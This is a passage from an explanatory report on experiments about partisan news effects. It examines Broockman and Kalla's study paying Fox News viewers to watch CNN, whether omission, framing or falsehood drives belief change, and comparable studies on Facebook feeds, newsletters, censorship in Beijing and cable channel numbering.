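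Broockman and Kalla think that participants' old opinions returned because they went back to their old viewing habits. In their account, a favourite channel "replenishes" its viewers' partisan beliefs every evening, so its influence depends on their continuing to watch. The timing fits this explanation, since opinions moved away from the Republican side while people watched CNN and moved back after they stopped. But people also forget things they learned two months ago, whatever they watch afterwards. Between the two surveys, Trump also lost an election and said he had won it, which gave everyone a great deal of new information. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to keep some participants on CNN until November, or to stop paying people to watch CNN while keeping them away from Fox News.

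If the researchers are right about replenishment, the fading is a reason to take the channel's influence more seriously, because a small effect renewed every night for years could matter more than a month-long experiment can show. If people were mostly forgetting, new facts from any source would fade in much the same way, and the experiment would be weaker evidence about the power of regular viewing.

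### What the published article changed

In their working paper, *The manifold effects of partisan media on viewers' beliefs and attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla focused on what partisan channels hide from their viewers and why that harms democracy. They asked how voters can hold a politician to account for misconduct they have never heard about.

The published version focuses on how partisans respond to news from the other side. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, PoliSciData's summary of the article, describes it as a test of motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge information by whether it supports what one already wants to believe. Fox News viewers who were shown a month of CNN learned a good deal about the subjects it covered, and their attitudes on those subjects became more moderate. Some versions of the theory predict that they would become angrier and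 more firmly Republican, which did not happen.

The support for these two claims is uneven. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment from the 2024 election campaign, lists some of the published article's results in standard deviations, which makes it possible to compare them:

| Outcome | Size of the change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower evaluation of Trump | about 0.07 SD | yes |
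| More Democratic-leaning preferences | 0.07 SD | yes |
| Higher evaluation of Biden | about 0.05 SD | no |
| More liberal attitudes on issues in the news | about 0.05 SD | no |

A change of 0.07 SD would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 53rd percentile. The shift on issues in the news was smaller, and too small to distinguish from chance. Support for voting by mail rose, but the evidence that a month of CNN moderated viewers' policy attitudes in general is weak. The article's title mentions both moderation and learning, but the evidence for learning is better, because the largest differences were in what people believed about events and candidates.

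These effects on opinion are small by most standards, but campaigns rarely achieve more. *How social media creators shape mass politics* cites an earlier analysis in which Kalla and Broockman pooled field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect on vote choice indistinguishable from zero. The Fox News viewers in Broockman and Kalla's study had also heard Trump attack CNN's credibility for years, and the researchers had thought these viewers might reject everything they saw on CNN.

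### Whom the result applies to

The College Fix's *Study seeks to show Fox News hides facts from viewers* reports that the researchers could afford to pay only one group. They chose Fox News viewers because Trump was president and they expected a partisan channel to protect a president of its own party. That made Fox News the channel most likely to hide the government's mistakes in 2020. They wrote that under a Democratic president they would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox News, and that they did not assume either channel was more objective.

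Nobody can be sure that paying CNN viewers to watch Fox News would have had a similar effect. According to News Literacy Matters, Kalla has said he would like to run that experiment. CNN viewers would probably learn things that CNN had left out, such as more about the Abraham Accords, but they may have had less to learn. Truth or Fiction cites a December 2021 poll in which at least three in ten Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents named each of several outlets as a main source of news, including CNN, MSNBC, CBS, NBC, public radio and two national newspapers. Among Republicans, only local television and Fox News reached that level. People who use several news sources are more likely to have heard a story that one of them left out.

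Broockman and Kalla also warn that their results may apply only to people who are willing to watch another channel for money. Viewers who refused might have rejected CNN's coverage and kept their views, while less committed viewers might have changed theirs more. In *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) argue that some people get into the habit of watching a partisan channel for reasons unrelated to politics and don't fully share its slant. The experiment provides little evidence about such viewers because its participants were overwhelmingly Republican.

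The experiment also compared one partisan source of news with another. Nobody was paid to watch neutral news or no news, and Broockman and Kalla point out that they changed the slant of what people watched rather than the amount of partisan television. The results therefore don't show how Fox News affects people who would otherwise watch football. The researchers also did not set out to measure whether partisan channels change what politicians do, what other outlets report or how much people donate.

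Finally, the month was unusual because it combined a deadly pandemic, nationwide protests and a presidential campaign. The two channels had plenty to disagree about, and a viewer who switched between them had more to learn than usual. In a quieter month, the channels might have overlapped more, and the same 23 hours of CNN might have changed fewer beliefs.

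## How much of the effect came from omission rather than framing or falsehood?

Omission probably caused some of the change in the Fox News viewers' beliefs in Broockman and Kalla's experiment, but nobody has measured how much, and several of the largest changes concerned false or exaggerated claims. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that partisan channels mislead mainly through what they leave out.

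Research outside television doesn't settle the question either. When newsletter readers received stories that one side's outlets had mostly ignored, three of the four had no detectable effect on their opinions. On Facebook, accurate but misleading headlines seem to have put far more people off COVID-19 vaccines than flagged falsehoods did, but mainly because far more people saw them.

### What Broockman and Kalla claimed

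Broockman and Kalla write in their working paper's abstract that the effects "stem in part" from partisan coverage filtering (quoted in Pleat, 2022, *Fox News viewers exposed to the truth can change their minds*). "In part" could mean 10 per cent or 90 per cent. In the same paper, they write that partisan channels also set agendas and frame the news. They reject the idea that channels only prime viewers by reminding them of what they already believe. They write that viewers learn a biased set of facts, "which appears to have consequences for their attitudes" (quoted in Truth or Fiction).

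Filtering is also broader than omission. Broockman and Kalla define it as "selectively reporting information about selectively chosen topics", so a channel that mentions long COVID once and Trump's precautions fifty times is filtering, even though it omits neither. Fox News said little about the severity of COVID-19 that month, but it did not omit the topic entirely. Even an exact figure for filtering would therefore include emphasis as well as omission.

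Journalists were less cautious and disagreed about which mechanism mattered. Mediaite wrote that the choice of topics "largely" leads viewers to a biased set of facts. Writing for Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative news outlets, Pleat presented the same results as evidence of an "echo chamber of lies".

The experiment can't separate the effect of omission from that of framing or falsehood, because switching to CNN changed the facts, framing and false claims viewers encountered all at once, along with the hosts, guests and tone. It measured only the combined effect on each belief.

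Paid viewers watched more CNN and less Fox News, and either change could have affected their answers. Broockman and Kalla told Picot that these viewers learned more information favorable to liberals about events CNN covered heavily, and less information favorable to conservatives about events Fox News covered heavily. The second difference could reflect CNN's omissions rather than Fox News's. Someone who watched CNN in mid-September may have learned about infection rates abroad but never heard of the Abraham Accords. To separate the effects of these changes, the researchers would have needed one group that added CNN without cutting back on Fox News, and another that cut back on Fox News without adding CNN.

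### Beliefs that point to omission

The best evidence that omission had an effect comes from facts that Fox News had barely mentioned. Paid viewers became more likely to accept that long COVID exists and that other countries had controlled the virus better. Viewers can't know these things until somebody tells them, so priming them or reframing the news they already get would not be enough.

Even here, omission may not explain the whole effect. In Twitter posts quoted by Mediaite, Broockman wrote that Fox News was largely telling viewers that COVID was "no big deal". A viewer who hears that every night might doubt reports of long-term illness even if she has come across them. CNN could have changed her mind by telling her about long-term illness, or by taking up time when she would otherwise have heard that the virus was mild.

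The paid viewers were more doubtful that Fox News would report Trump's misdeeds, which suggests that they noticed omission, or at least came to suspect it. This doesn't show that omission caused the other changes, because a viewer could decide that Fox News hides bad news about Trump without learning any of that news.

Answers changed on subjects that the two channels covered differently and stayed the same on subjects that neither covered directly. Omission could explain this pattern, but so could framing or falsehood, since a channel can't frame or misreport a subject it never mentions.

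### Beliefs that omission can't explain alone

Paid viewers became less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots. Omission alone can't create that belief, because somebody first has to suggest that a theft is under way. According to Broockman's posts, the control group was hearing that on Fox News, along with claims that Biden and the Democrats were cheering on violent protests. The paid viewers may have changed their answers because they heard these claims less often, or because CNN contradicted them.

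The sizes of the changes don't suggest that omission had the larger effect either. Beliefs about Biden's supporters and violence against the police moved about twice as far as beliefs about long COVID and other countries' success. That doesn't mean false or exaggerated claims were twice as powerful as omission, because some beliefs may have had less room to change. If nine in ten viewers already accepted that long COVID existed, for instance, that share could not have risen by more than 10 percentage points.

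In some cases people believe a false claim only because a fact that contradicts it was omitted. For example, Fox News viewers would have found it harder to believe the network's suggestions that Biden supported defunding the police if they had regularly seen him say he opposed it. If either removing the claim or adding his statement would have prevented the mistake, it makes little sense to ask whether the claim or the omission caused it.

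### Readers who received the missing stories

Researchers can isolate the effect of omission by leaving people's usual news unchanged and adding a story that one side's outlets ignored. *Beyond partisan filters* (Bram, Pierri and Zhang, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind with readers of the Blindspot Report, a weekly email from Ground News, a company that compares how left-leaning and right-leaning outlets cover the same events. The email had about 115,000 subscribers at the time.

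The experiment used four stories from July 2021:

| Story | Which side mostly ignored it | That side's share of the coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The Biden administration would return refugees fleeing Cuba by sea | Left | 9% |
| The administration thought COVID-19 was as likely to have come from a laboratory as from contact with animals | Left | 13% |
| Spencer Cox, a Republican governor, said vaccine misinformation was killing people | Right | 10% |
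| Leaked Kremlin papers described a plot to put Trump in the White House | Right | 25% |

Subscribers answered a survey on a Monday. On Tuesday, they received one of two randomly assigned versions of the newsletter, which contained different stories from the four. A follow-up survey went out on Wednesday, and 1,234 newsletter recipients completed both surveys. For each issue, they said how important it was, where they stood, how far apart they thought the two parties' politicians were, and whether they approved of how those politicians handled it.

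None of the 16 effects the study tested, from four questions about each of four issues, was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. With 16 tests, at least one is quite likely to look significant by chance, so the threshold for each was a p-value below 0.05 divided by 16, or about 0.003.

An average over all readers could hide an effect, however, because each story filled a gap for only one party's supporters. When Bram and colleagues looked at Democrats and Republicans separately, three of the four stories still had no effect. Democrats who received the fourth story, about Cuban refugees, saw less difference between the parties on the issue, and Republicans who received it became more favourable to welcoming the refugees. Biden had promised during his campaign to admit more refugees, so the news probably surprised both groups.

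The result for Democrats is fairly strong. Among those who Ground News confirmed had opened the email, the perceived gap between the parties narrowed by 0.16 on the study's scale, with a standard error of 0.04. A result four standard errors from zero would rarely occur by chance, even after several dozen comparisons. The result for Republicans is weaker, at 0.08 with a standard error of 0.05, and it isn't evidence about omission by right-leaning outlets, because they had covered the story. That leaves one clear case in which a story changed the minds of people whose outlets had ignored it.

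This seems to be evidence against the idea that omission caused most of the effect, but the test was weak. Only 642 of the 1,234 readers had definitely opened the email when the second survey went out. If only half of a group reads a story, the group's average changes half as much as the average among those who read it. One email is also much less exposure than the 23 hours of CNN that Broockman and Kalla's viewers watched.

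The study also measured opinions and did not test whether readers had learned the facts in the stories. The Fox News viewers changed their beliefs about events more than their policy views. The clearest effect in the newsletter experiment was on Democrats' perception of how far apart the parties were, which is closer to a factual belief than to a policy view.

The sample was unusual in ways that could have affected the result in either direction. Participants had signed up to learn what partisan outlets ignore, so they may have been more open than most people to changing their minds. But such people are also more likely to have heard the stories already. Bram and colleagues suggest that most of them may have known about election interference, the laboratory theory and vaccine misinformation. CNN, for example, had covered the story about the origins of the virus. Participants who already knew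 these stories were not missing any facts.

The newsletter also showed how much of each story's coverage came from the left and from the right, so readers learned about a story and about one side's failure to cover it at the same time. Democrats may have reacted partly to learning that left-leaning outlets had kept quiet about Cuban refugees.

If surprise explains why only one story worked, the harm done by an omission depends on what people would have guessed without the missing fact. A Democrat who assumed that Biden was welcoming Cuban refugees had a false belief that the story could correct. A reader who would have guessed the truth anyway loses little when her newspaper leaves it out. Counting omitted stories, or the words devoted to them, can't measure that harm.

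### Effect per view and total effect

A rare lie may mislead a larger share of the people who see it than a slanted selection of facts does, and still mislead fewer people overall. Suppose the Courier falsely reports that the water came back after two days, on an inside page that only 1,000 people read. If 10% of them believe it, the lie misleads 100 people. If the paper also never mentions the burst main, and this misleads 2% of its 50,000 readers, the omission misleads 1,000 people. The omission misleads ten times as many people, even though the lie is five times as likely to mislead each person who reads it.

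Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured both quantities for COVID-19 vaccine news on Facebook in a 2024 *Science* paper. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and tested how each headline affected their intention to get vaccinated. They used these results, other people's ratings of the headlines, and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that were popular on Facebook in early 2021. They then combined each prediction with Facebook's data on how many users had seen the link.

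Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more harm per view than unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine. But flagged links received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links, or 0.3 per cent. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, from a news service at the University of Minnesota, reports that flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while the unflagged stories lowered it by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

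Since each view of an unflagged story did less harm, these figures imply that unflagged stories had more than 46 times as many views as flagged ones, or over 400 million. One *Chicago Tribune* headline accounted for 54.9 million of those views. It reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine and that health officials were investigating why. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably never read past the headline.

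The 46-fold difference is not a ratio of omission to falsehood, because the headline about the doctor's death combined omission with framing. The death was real, but the headline misled by implying a cause and leaving out how rarely such deaths happen and how many occur by coincidence. A purer case of omission comes from the 2020 election campaign, when the most popular story on Facebook was about discarded military ballots that were mostly votes for Trump. As Allen notes in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), the headline left out that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

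Unflagged stories also aren't necessarily true, because fact-checkers can't check everything. Websites with poor reputations for accuracy received 5.1 per cent of the views, or about 138 million, far more than the flagged links received. On the extreme assumption that all of those views went to false anti-vaccine stories, and that each did as much harm as a flagged one, the difference could shrink from 46-fold to about twofold, with true stories still doing more harm in total.

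The estimates depend on other assumptions too. The researchers extrapolated from 130 headlines to 13,206 links, and people probably look at headlines more carefully in a survey than when scrolling through Facebook. Participants also reported their intentions, which people don't always act on. Allen describes her figure of about 3 million people who might otherwise have been vaccinated as a "back-of-the-envelope estimate".

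Even if the estimates are right, they may not apply to cable news. False stories had a small total effect on Facebook because few people saw them, but everyone watching a prime-time programme hears the host's false claims, just as everyone watching misses what the programme leaves out. Whether falsehood or omission has the larger effect on cable therefore depends on how often a channel does each, how strongly each affects a viewer, and how many viewers hear a correction or the missing facts elsewhere. Nobody has measured all of these for Fox News or CNN.

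### How an experiment could divide the effect

To measure how much of the effect came from omission, researchers would have to vary omission, framing and falsehood independently. They could write eight versions of a report on the mayor's year, one for each combination, and randomly assign readers to them. Half of the versions would leave out the water company's log, which shows that the supply was off for nine days. Half would present the rest of the news as signs of progress, while the others described the same facts neutrally. Half would contain the false claim that the water came back after two days. Versions without the log would include an unrelated fact in its place, so that leaving it out didn't make the report shorter.

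Write *O*, *F* and *D* for omission, framing and distortion, each equal to 1 in the versions that contain it and 0 in the others. The average reader's belief about how well the mayor handled the outage is then:

belief = *b* + *oO* + *fF* + *dD* + *pOF* + *qOD* + *rFD* + *sOFD*

Here *b* is the belief of readers who got the honest report, and *o*, *f* and *d* are the effects of each technique by itself. The last four terms are any extra effects, positive or negative, of combining the techniques. Comparing the fully slanted report with the honest one gives only the sum *o* + *f* + *d* + *p* + *q* + *r* + *s*. A switch between channels also gives only one number for seven unknowns. With eight versions of the report, researchers could estimate all seven.

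Researchers might still not get a single figure for omission's share of the effect. Suppose leaving out the log raises the percentage of readers who think the mayor handled the outage well by 5 points. The false claim raises it by only 1 point when the report includes the log, because most readers trust the log. Together, the omission and the false claim raise it by 10 points. If we start from the honest report and add the omission first, each technique accounts for 5 points. If we add the false claim first, it accounts for 1 point and the omission for the other 9. Omission's share is therefore 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the order. Averaging the two gives 70 per cent, but this is a convention for dividing an effect that the techniques partly produced together.

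Such an experiment would also have to be large. Suppose the fully slanted report changes a belief by 10 points and framing contributes 3 of them. On a question that divides readers evenly, researchers would need roughly 8,700 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting framing's contribution, compared with the 763 in Broockman and Kalla's study. The result would apply only to reports with the same mixture of techniques, so researchers studying a real channel would first have to count how often it omits, frames and misstates facts.

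A television experiment could leave people's viewing unchanged. Some Fox News viewers would receive a short nightly bulletin, in neutral language, of important facts the channel had left out. Other groups would receive corrections of its false claims, neutral retellings of stories it had covered, or some combination of the three. The Blindspot Report experiment resembles one night of the omitted-facts bulletin, with readers who had asked for it.

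### The closest test so far

No published experiment appears to have varied omission, framing and falsehood independently, but one comes close. In *Falsehoods offer no persuasive advantage over selective facts*, Watts describes a randomised experiment with articles written by large language models. The articles were either positive or negative about their subject. Some used only selected facts from mainstream news reports, some exaggerated, and some contained fabrications. Lying had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than selecting facts did.

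This seems to conflict with the Facebook study, in which flagged falsehoods did more harm per view. But the false headlines may have been more persuasive because they were more alarming, rather than because they were false. In that study, how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful reliably predicted its effect, and a fabricated story about microchips can be more alarming than most true ones.

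The experiment therefore supports the view that selected facts can change opinions as much as lies can, but not that they usually change them more. It doesn't separate omission from framing, because a positive article both chooses favourable facts and presents them favourably. It also measured feelings and opinions, which selected true facts may be unusually good at changing. Readers who hear only about the tram and the homicide figures may come to like the mayor as much as readers who were told a lie, but they are unlikely to believe that the water came back after two days unless someone tells them so.

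## Do other experiments that changed people's news agree?

Other experiments agree only in part. Students in Beijing who read uncensored foreign news learned a good deal from it and became more critical of their government, and those effects lasted. Experiments that made smaller changes, such as adding an outlet to someone's Facebook feed, usually altered what people saw without changing their political opinions.

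The results are easier to reconcile when we compare how much of the new source people took in, how much of it they didn't already know, and whether they kept using it. Like the experiment that switched people from Fox News to CNN, these experiments don't isolate the effect of omission.

### Uncensored news in Beijing

China's government blocks many foreign news sites, including the BBC and the *New York Times*, and heavily censors domestic coverage of subjects such as official corruption. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people can get round the block. They randomly assigned 1,800 university students in Beijing either to censored internet or to free software that gave them uncensored access for 18 months. For four of those months, they also gave modest rewards to some of the students with the software for visiting Western news sites.

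Without rewards, nearly half of the students never used the software, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. Students who had received rewards kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped, and by the end about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students were paying for their own access. Chen and Yang think the students had shown little interest earlier probably because they underestimated how useful the news would be. They consider fear of the government an unlikely explanation, since a temporary reward would not have removed that fear. Yang told the American Economic Association that access isn't enough and that people also need to be told where to look.

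Students who read the foreign news knew more about events that Chinese media had censored. They also expected slower economic growth, trusted the government less and were more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, though no more likely to protest. Across the measures combined, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. If scores follow a bell curve, that is about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly three times the change in Trump ratings among Fox News viewers in Broockman and Kalla's study. The comparison is loose because the Beijing students' scores combine knowledge with opinions and intentions.

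Of the experiments that changed people's news, this one comes closest to supplying facts that a whole media system had left out. But students who read about a corruption case in the *New York Times* also read that newspaper's view of the Chinese government, so we can't attribute all of the experiment's effects to the missing facts.

Chen and Yang also calculate that the facts spread too little between students to inform the whole student body, given how few students had uncensored access before the experiment. When a student who read foreign news learned about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang could observe only roommates, so they may have missed facts that passed between friends or classmates.

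### Changing a feed or a home page

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) describes an experiment that made a much gentler change. In early 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 American Facebook users and invited randomly chosen ones to subscribe to up to four liberal or four conservative outlets, such as MSNBC or Fox News. He paid nobody to subscribe or read, but 48 per cent of those offered outlets from the opposing side subscribed to at least one, compared with 59 per cent of those offered outlets from their own side.

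The subscriptions changed what people read. Over the next two weeks, the news sites visited by the liberal-outlet and conservative-outlet groups differed in slant by 14 per cent of the usual difference between liberals and conservatives. Two months later, people who had subscribed to opposing outlets were slightly less hostile to the other party than people who had subscribed to like-minded ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. On a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, the gap between their ratings of the two parties was about one degree narrower. This effect is small, but the same gap widened by only 4 to 10 degrees among Americans between 1996 and 2016, depending on the survey sample.

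Levy found no effect on political opinions, which he measured with 20 questions about issues and politicians in the news. More than 17,000 people answered the final survey, so a small sample can't explain the result. But his main outcomes were opinions and feelings, whereas the Fox News viewers changed most in what they believed had happened or would happen.

Facebook's algorithm also weakened the experiment. It decides which posts appear in a user's feed, and it showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones even after they had subscribed. The American Economic Association points out in its summary of the study that a cable company, by contrast, doesn't remove Fox News programmes from the line-up of a liberal who watches MSNBC.

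During the 2018 midterm campaign, Andrew Guess and three colleagues changed people's default source of news. They offered to pay about 1,000 members of an American survey panel to make Fox News or the left-leaning site HuffPost their browser's home page and follow it on social media. The new reading habits lasted at least eight weeks. Participants briefly learned more about recent events, but the researchers found little evidence of any effect on their opinions or their feelings about the parties. The only lasting change was that both groups trusted mainstream media less, an effect still visible up to a year later.

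Other research also found no simple pattern in how trust changed. In *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* (2022), Searles, Darr and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of an online news portal for a week. Democrats who saw more news from outlets on the other side became less convinced that Fox News was unfair, but the equivalent exposure did not make Republicans less critical of MSNBC. Republicans who saw more news from their own side unexpectedly became more likely to call Fox News unfair.

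In another experiment, with 23,377 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with the site's owner, Meta, to reduce the share of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. The change lasted three months around the 2020 election. Users whose feeds were changed saw more from sources on the other side, but none of eight measures changed, including hostility to the other party, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects.

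This is good evidence that Facebook feeds weren't keeping Americans polarized from month to month, but weaker evidence about news omission. Political news made up only a small part of what people saw on Facebook, so most of the posts that disappeared probably weren't about politics. The researchers also didn't choose the replacement posts to supply missing facts, and participants could still watch whatever they liked on television.

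An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests another reason why removing a source may do little. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks (published in 2026). People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on some subjects, such as the criminal investigations into Trump, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the researchers turned it off. If a source changes what people seek out for themselves, an experiment that removes the source could miss its effect.

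*How social media creators shape mass politics*, the field experiment from the 2024 campaign, is closer to Broockman and Kalla's Fox News experiment. The researchers encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-leaning creators from August to December and paid some of them to answer quizzes about the videos. The paid participants learned more about politics and took more liberal positions on policy. In both experiments, participants who were rewarded for paying attention changed measurably.

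### Which readers does an article persuade?

People who watch the other side's channel for money may differ from those who would never do so. In *Persuading the Enemy*, de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues tested whether preferences affect persuasion. They asked 7,298 Americans whether they would rather read an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. Half of the participants then chose an article, while the other half received one at random. The political articles were about legalising marijuana and were nearly identical, except that the Fox News version opposed legalisation and the MSNBC version supported it.

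Among people who chose what to read, Fox News readers were 16 points more opposed to legalisation than MSNBC readers on a 100-point scale. Most of that gap must have existed before they read anything, because the randomly assigned articles had much smaller effects. Reading Fox News instead of MSNBC made people who preferred the Food Network 4 points more opposed and people who preferred Fox News 3.5 points more opposed. Among people who preferred MSNBC, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

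The result for people who preferred Fox News is ambiguous. They may have moved towards Fox News's position after reading its article, or towards MSNBC's after reading the MSNBC article, and comparing readers of the two articles can't show which happened.

Most of the same researchers later found that the answer depended on how they measured people's news preferences. In *Media Measurement Matters*, Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues repeated the experiment with articles on education policy and 3,513 people, nearly all of whom had agreed to let a company record which websites they visited. When the researchers grouped people by the channel they said they preferred, fans of Fox News became a little more liberal after reading MSNBC, and fans of MSNBC became a little more conservative after reading Fox News.

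When the researchers grouped people by the news sites they had actually visited, that openness disappeared. People with one-sided reading habits didn't noticeably respond to the opposing outlet, and any movement was towards their own side's article. People with mixed habits, and people who read little news, were easier to persuade. Perhaps people who name Fox News in a survey are often expressing party loyalty while reading a wide range of sites. Wittenberg and colleagues caution that many of the differences between groups weren't statistically significant, so their study casts doubt on cross-party persuasion but doesn't disprove it.

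Broockman and Kalla's results seem to contradict this, because they chose their participants by measured viewing and still found that CNN changed what those viewers believed. But Wittenberg and colleagues gave people two short articles on education, a subject on which the parties weren't sharply divided. Broockman and Kalla's Fox News viewers watched about 23 hours of CNN, much of it about events Fox had hardly mentioned. A committed partisan might reject an argument for a different charter school policy and still accept that long COVID exists.

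### Do the effects last, and do they add up?

Broockman and Kalla suggest that a partisan channel keeps its influence by renewing its viewers' beliefs every night. This requires the effect of one night's viewing to last until the next, and there is now some evidence that it does. In July 2021, political scientists randomly assigned 3,367 Americans to watch a short MSNBC clip in favour of breaking up large technology companies, a Fox News clip against it, or a cookery clip. They then asked which of nine companies should be broken up. On average, the MSNBC group chose about 0.49 more companies than the cookery group, and 0.23 more a week later. The Fox News group chose 0.31 fewer than the cookery group at first and 0.11 fewer a week later, though the later difference could have been chance.

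So about half of each effect, or somewhat more, had disappeared within a week. Two related experiments with written articles gave less consistent results. In one, a Fox News article on marijuana seemed to have a larger effect two weeks later than on the day people read it. Random variation probably explains part of that, and participants could also choose a second article in between. Many people also dropped out of each of the three experiments, and only 54 per cent of those who saw the technology clips answered the second survey.

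The total effect of regular viewing depends on how much of each week's effect lasts. Suppose that one week of a channel moves a viewer's opinion by 1 point and that half of any change disappears every week. After many weeks, her opinion will have moved by about 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 points, and more viewing will only keep it there. But real opinion changes may not keep halving. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby found that the effect of newspaper opinion pieces fell by about half in ten days and then stayed at that level for up to a month. If part of each effect never fades, years of viewing could move people much further.

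An experiment to settle this would be hard to run. The political scientists who tested the marijuana articles also tested whether two articles had a larger effect than one, but they had at most 148 people for each combination of articles, and the results were far too uncertain to use. They calculate that even a simplified version would need about 12,000 participants if the second article had as much effect as the first, and more if it had less, as they expect.

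### How can Fox News affect votes if a month of CNN doesn't?

Economists have used an accident of channel numbering to estimate the long-run effect of watching Fox News. When Fox News launched in 1996, many cable companies were adding channels and often numbered them in the order they arrived, so it might be channel 25 in one town and 65 in another. People tend to watch channels with lower numbers more. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) compared places where Fox News had a low number with places where it had a high one. Lowering the channel number by a typical amount (one standard deviation) led people to watch about 2.5 more minutes of Fox News a week, which raised the Republican presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points.

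This method would fail if cable companies had given Fox News lower numbers in conservative towns. They don't seem to have done so. The channel's number was unrelated to how a county had voted in 1996. It was also unrelated to how much local satellite subscribers watched Fox News, and they all had the same national line-up.

The 2.5 minutes a week is an average, so the effect on votes could come from a few people who watched much more. If one person in 100 started watching about four hours a week and the other 99 watched no more than before, the average would rise by about 2.5 minutes. A 0.3-point gain for the Republicans would then mean that about three in ten of the new viewers changed their votes, which is a large effect on a small number of people.

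Martin and Yurukoglu then used a model of viewing and voting to estimate that, without Fox News, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been 0.46 percentage points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The estimated effect increased as the channel's audience grew and its slant became more conservative. For MSNBC, their estimate of the effect of extra viewing was close to zero but imprecise.

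The estimate for 2000 is the most trustworthy because a different method gives a similar answer. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns that had Fox News in 2000 with towns that didn't. Nearly 40 per cent of the places they counted as having no Fox News on cable did have it, and an estimate updated to correct this is between 0.26 and 0.36 points. The figures for 2004 and 2008 rely more on the model, which extrapolates from small differences in viewing to a country with no Fox News.

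Even if the larger figures are right, they don't conflict with Broockman and Kalla's finding of no effect on votes, because the two studies had different kinds of viewers. Someone who comes across Fox News because it is on channel 25 may be an independent or a lukewarm Democrat, whose vote Fox News could win. More than nine in ten of Broockman and Kalla's participants were already Republicans. CNN would have had to undo a long-standing loyalty in four weeks to change their votes, and most of them had gone back to Fox News well before election day.

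Martin and Yurukoglu's model also allows for a feedback loop that may be too slow to show up in a month. People who watch a slanted channel move towards its views, so they like it more and watch more of it. Finally, even if about 90 per cent of people in both of Broockman and Kalla's groups had voted for Trump, chance could easily have produced a gap of about 4 points between the groups, which is many times the estimated effect of Fox News on the 2000 election.

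### How many viewers also watch the other side?

Relatively few viewers who share a partisan channel's politics also watch channels from the other side, so CNN, for example, does not usually fill in what Fox News leaves out for its viewers. Broockman and Kalla found this by combining television viewing records with voter files and surveys. PoliSciData's summary, *One in Seven Americans Watch Partisan TV Heavily*, reports that about one American in seven watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and that about a quarter of Republican primary voters watch that much Fox News.

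Eight hours a month is only about 16 minutes a day, so many of these "heavy" viewers don't watch very much. They also aren't all loyal supporters of the channel's party. PoliSciData reports that weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party make up more than half of partisan channels' audiences. A channel might plausibly change these people's votes, which makes Martin and Yurukoglu's estimates easier to believe.

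The TV data may overstate how isolated viewers are. According to PsyPost's *Partisan TV consumption more widespread and isolated than previously thought*, the data leave out radio, print, online news and anything people watch away from home. A man who watches Fox News every evening and reads CNN's website at work would look as if he never saw the other side. Some of the records cover whole households, which can make viewers look less isolated than they are. If a man watches only Fox News and his wife watches only CNN, the household seems to watch both.

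Other research also finds more isolation on television than online. A team that tracked Americans' television and web use from 2016 to 2019 found that about 17 per cent had a politically one-sided diet of television news, compared with 4 per cent for online news, according to Digital Content Next's *Concerned about algorithmic effects on filter bubbles* (2022). The one-sided television viewers also tended to stay that way for longer. Wittenberg and colleagues compared the political slant of the news sites people visited, and found that the visits of people who preferred Fox News overlapped by almost two-thirds with those of people who preferred MSNBC. An experiment that switches a devoted Fox News viewer to CNN is therefore more likely to show her something new than one that adds an opposing outlet to someone's Facebook feed, which may already be mixed.

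### Why some changes in news matter more than others

| Experiment | What changed | Reward for paying attention? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Yang | Access to blocked foreign news for 18 months | Yes, for four months | More knowledge and more criticism of the government, both lasting |
| Broockman and Kalla | About 23 hours of CNN in four weeks | Yes | Changed beliefs about events, mostly gone after two months |
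| Levy | Posts from up to four new outlets | No | Slightly less hostility, no change in opinions |
| Guess and colleagues | A partisan home page and social media feed | No, only for changing the settings | Brief gain in knowledge, little change in opinions |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer like-minded posts for three months | No | No measurable change in attitudes |

The amount of news people took in explains much of the pattern. The two experiments with the clearest effects on beliefs also rewarded people for paying attention to the new source. Without rewards, the Beijing students ignored the foreign press, and Levy's participants could scroll past any post they didn't like. Offering access without rewards shows what happens when a source becomes easier to reach, which is often what a policymaker wants to know, but it shows less about how the source affects people who spend hours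 with it.

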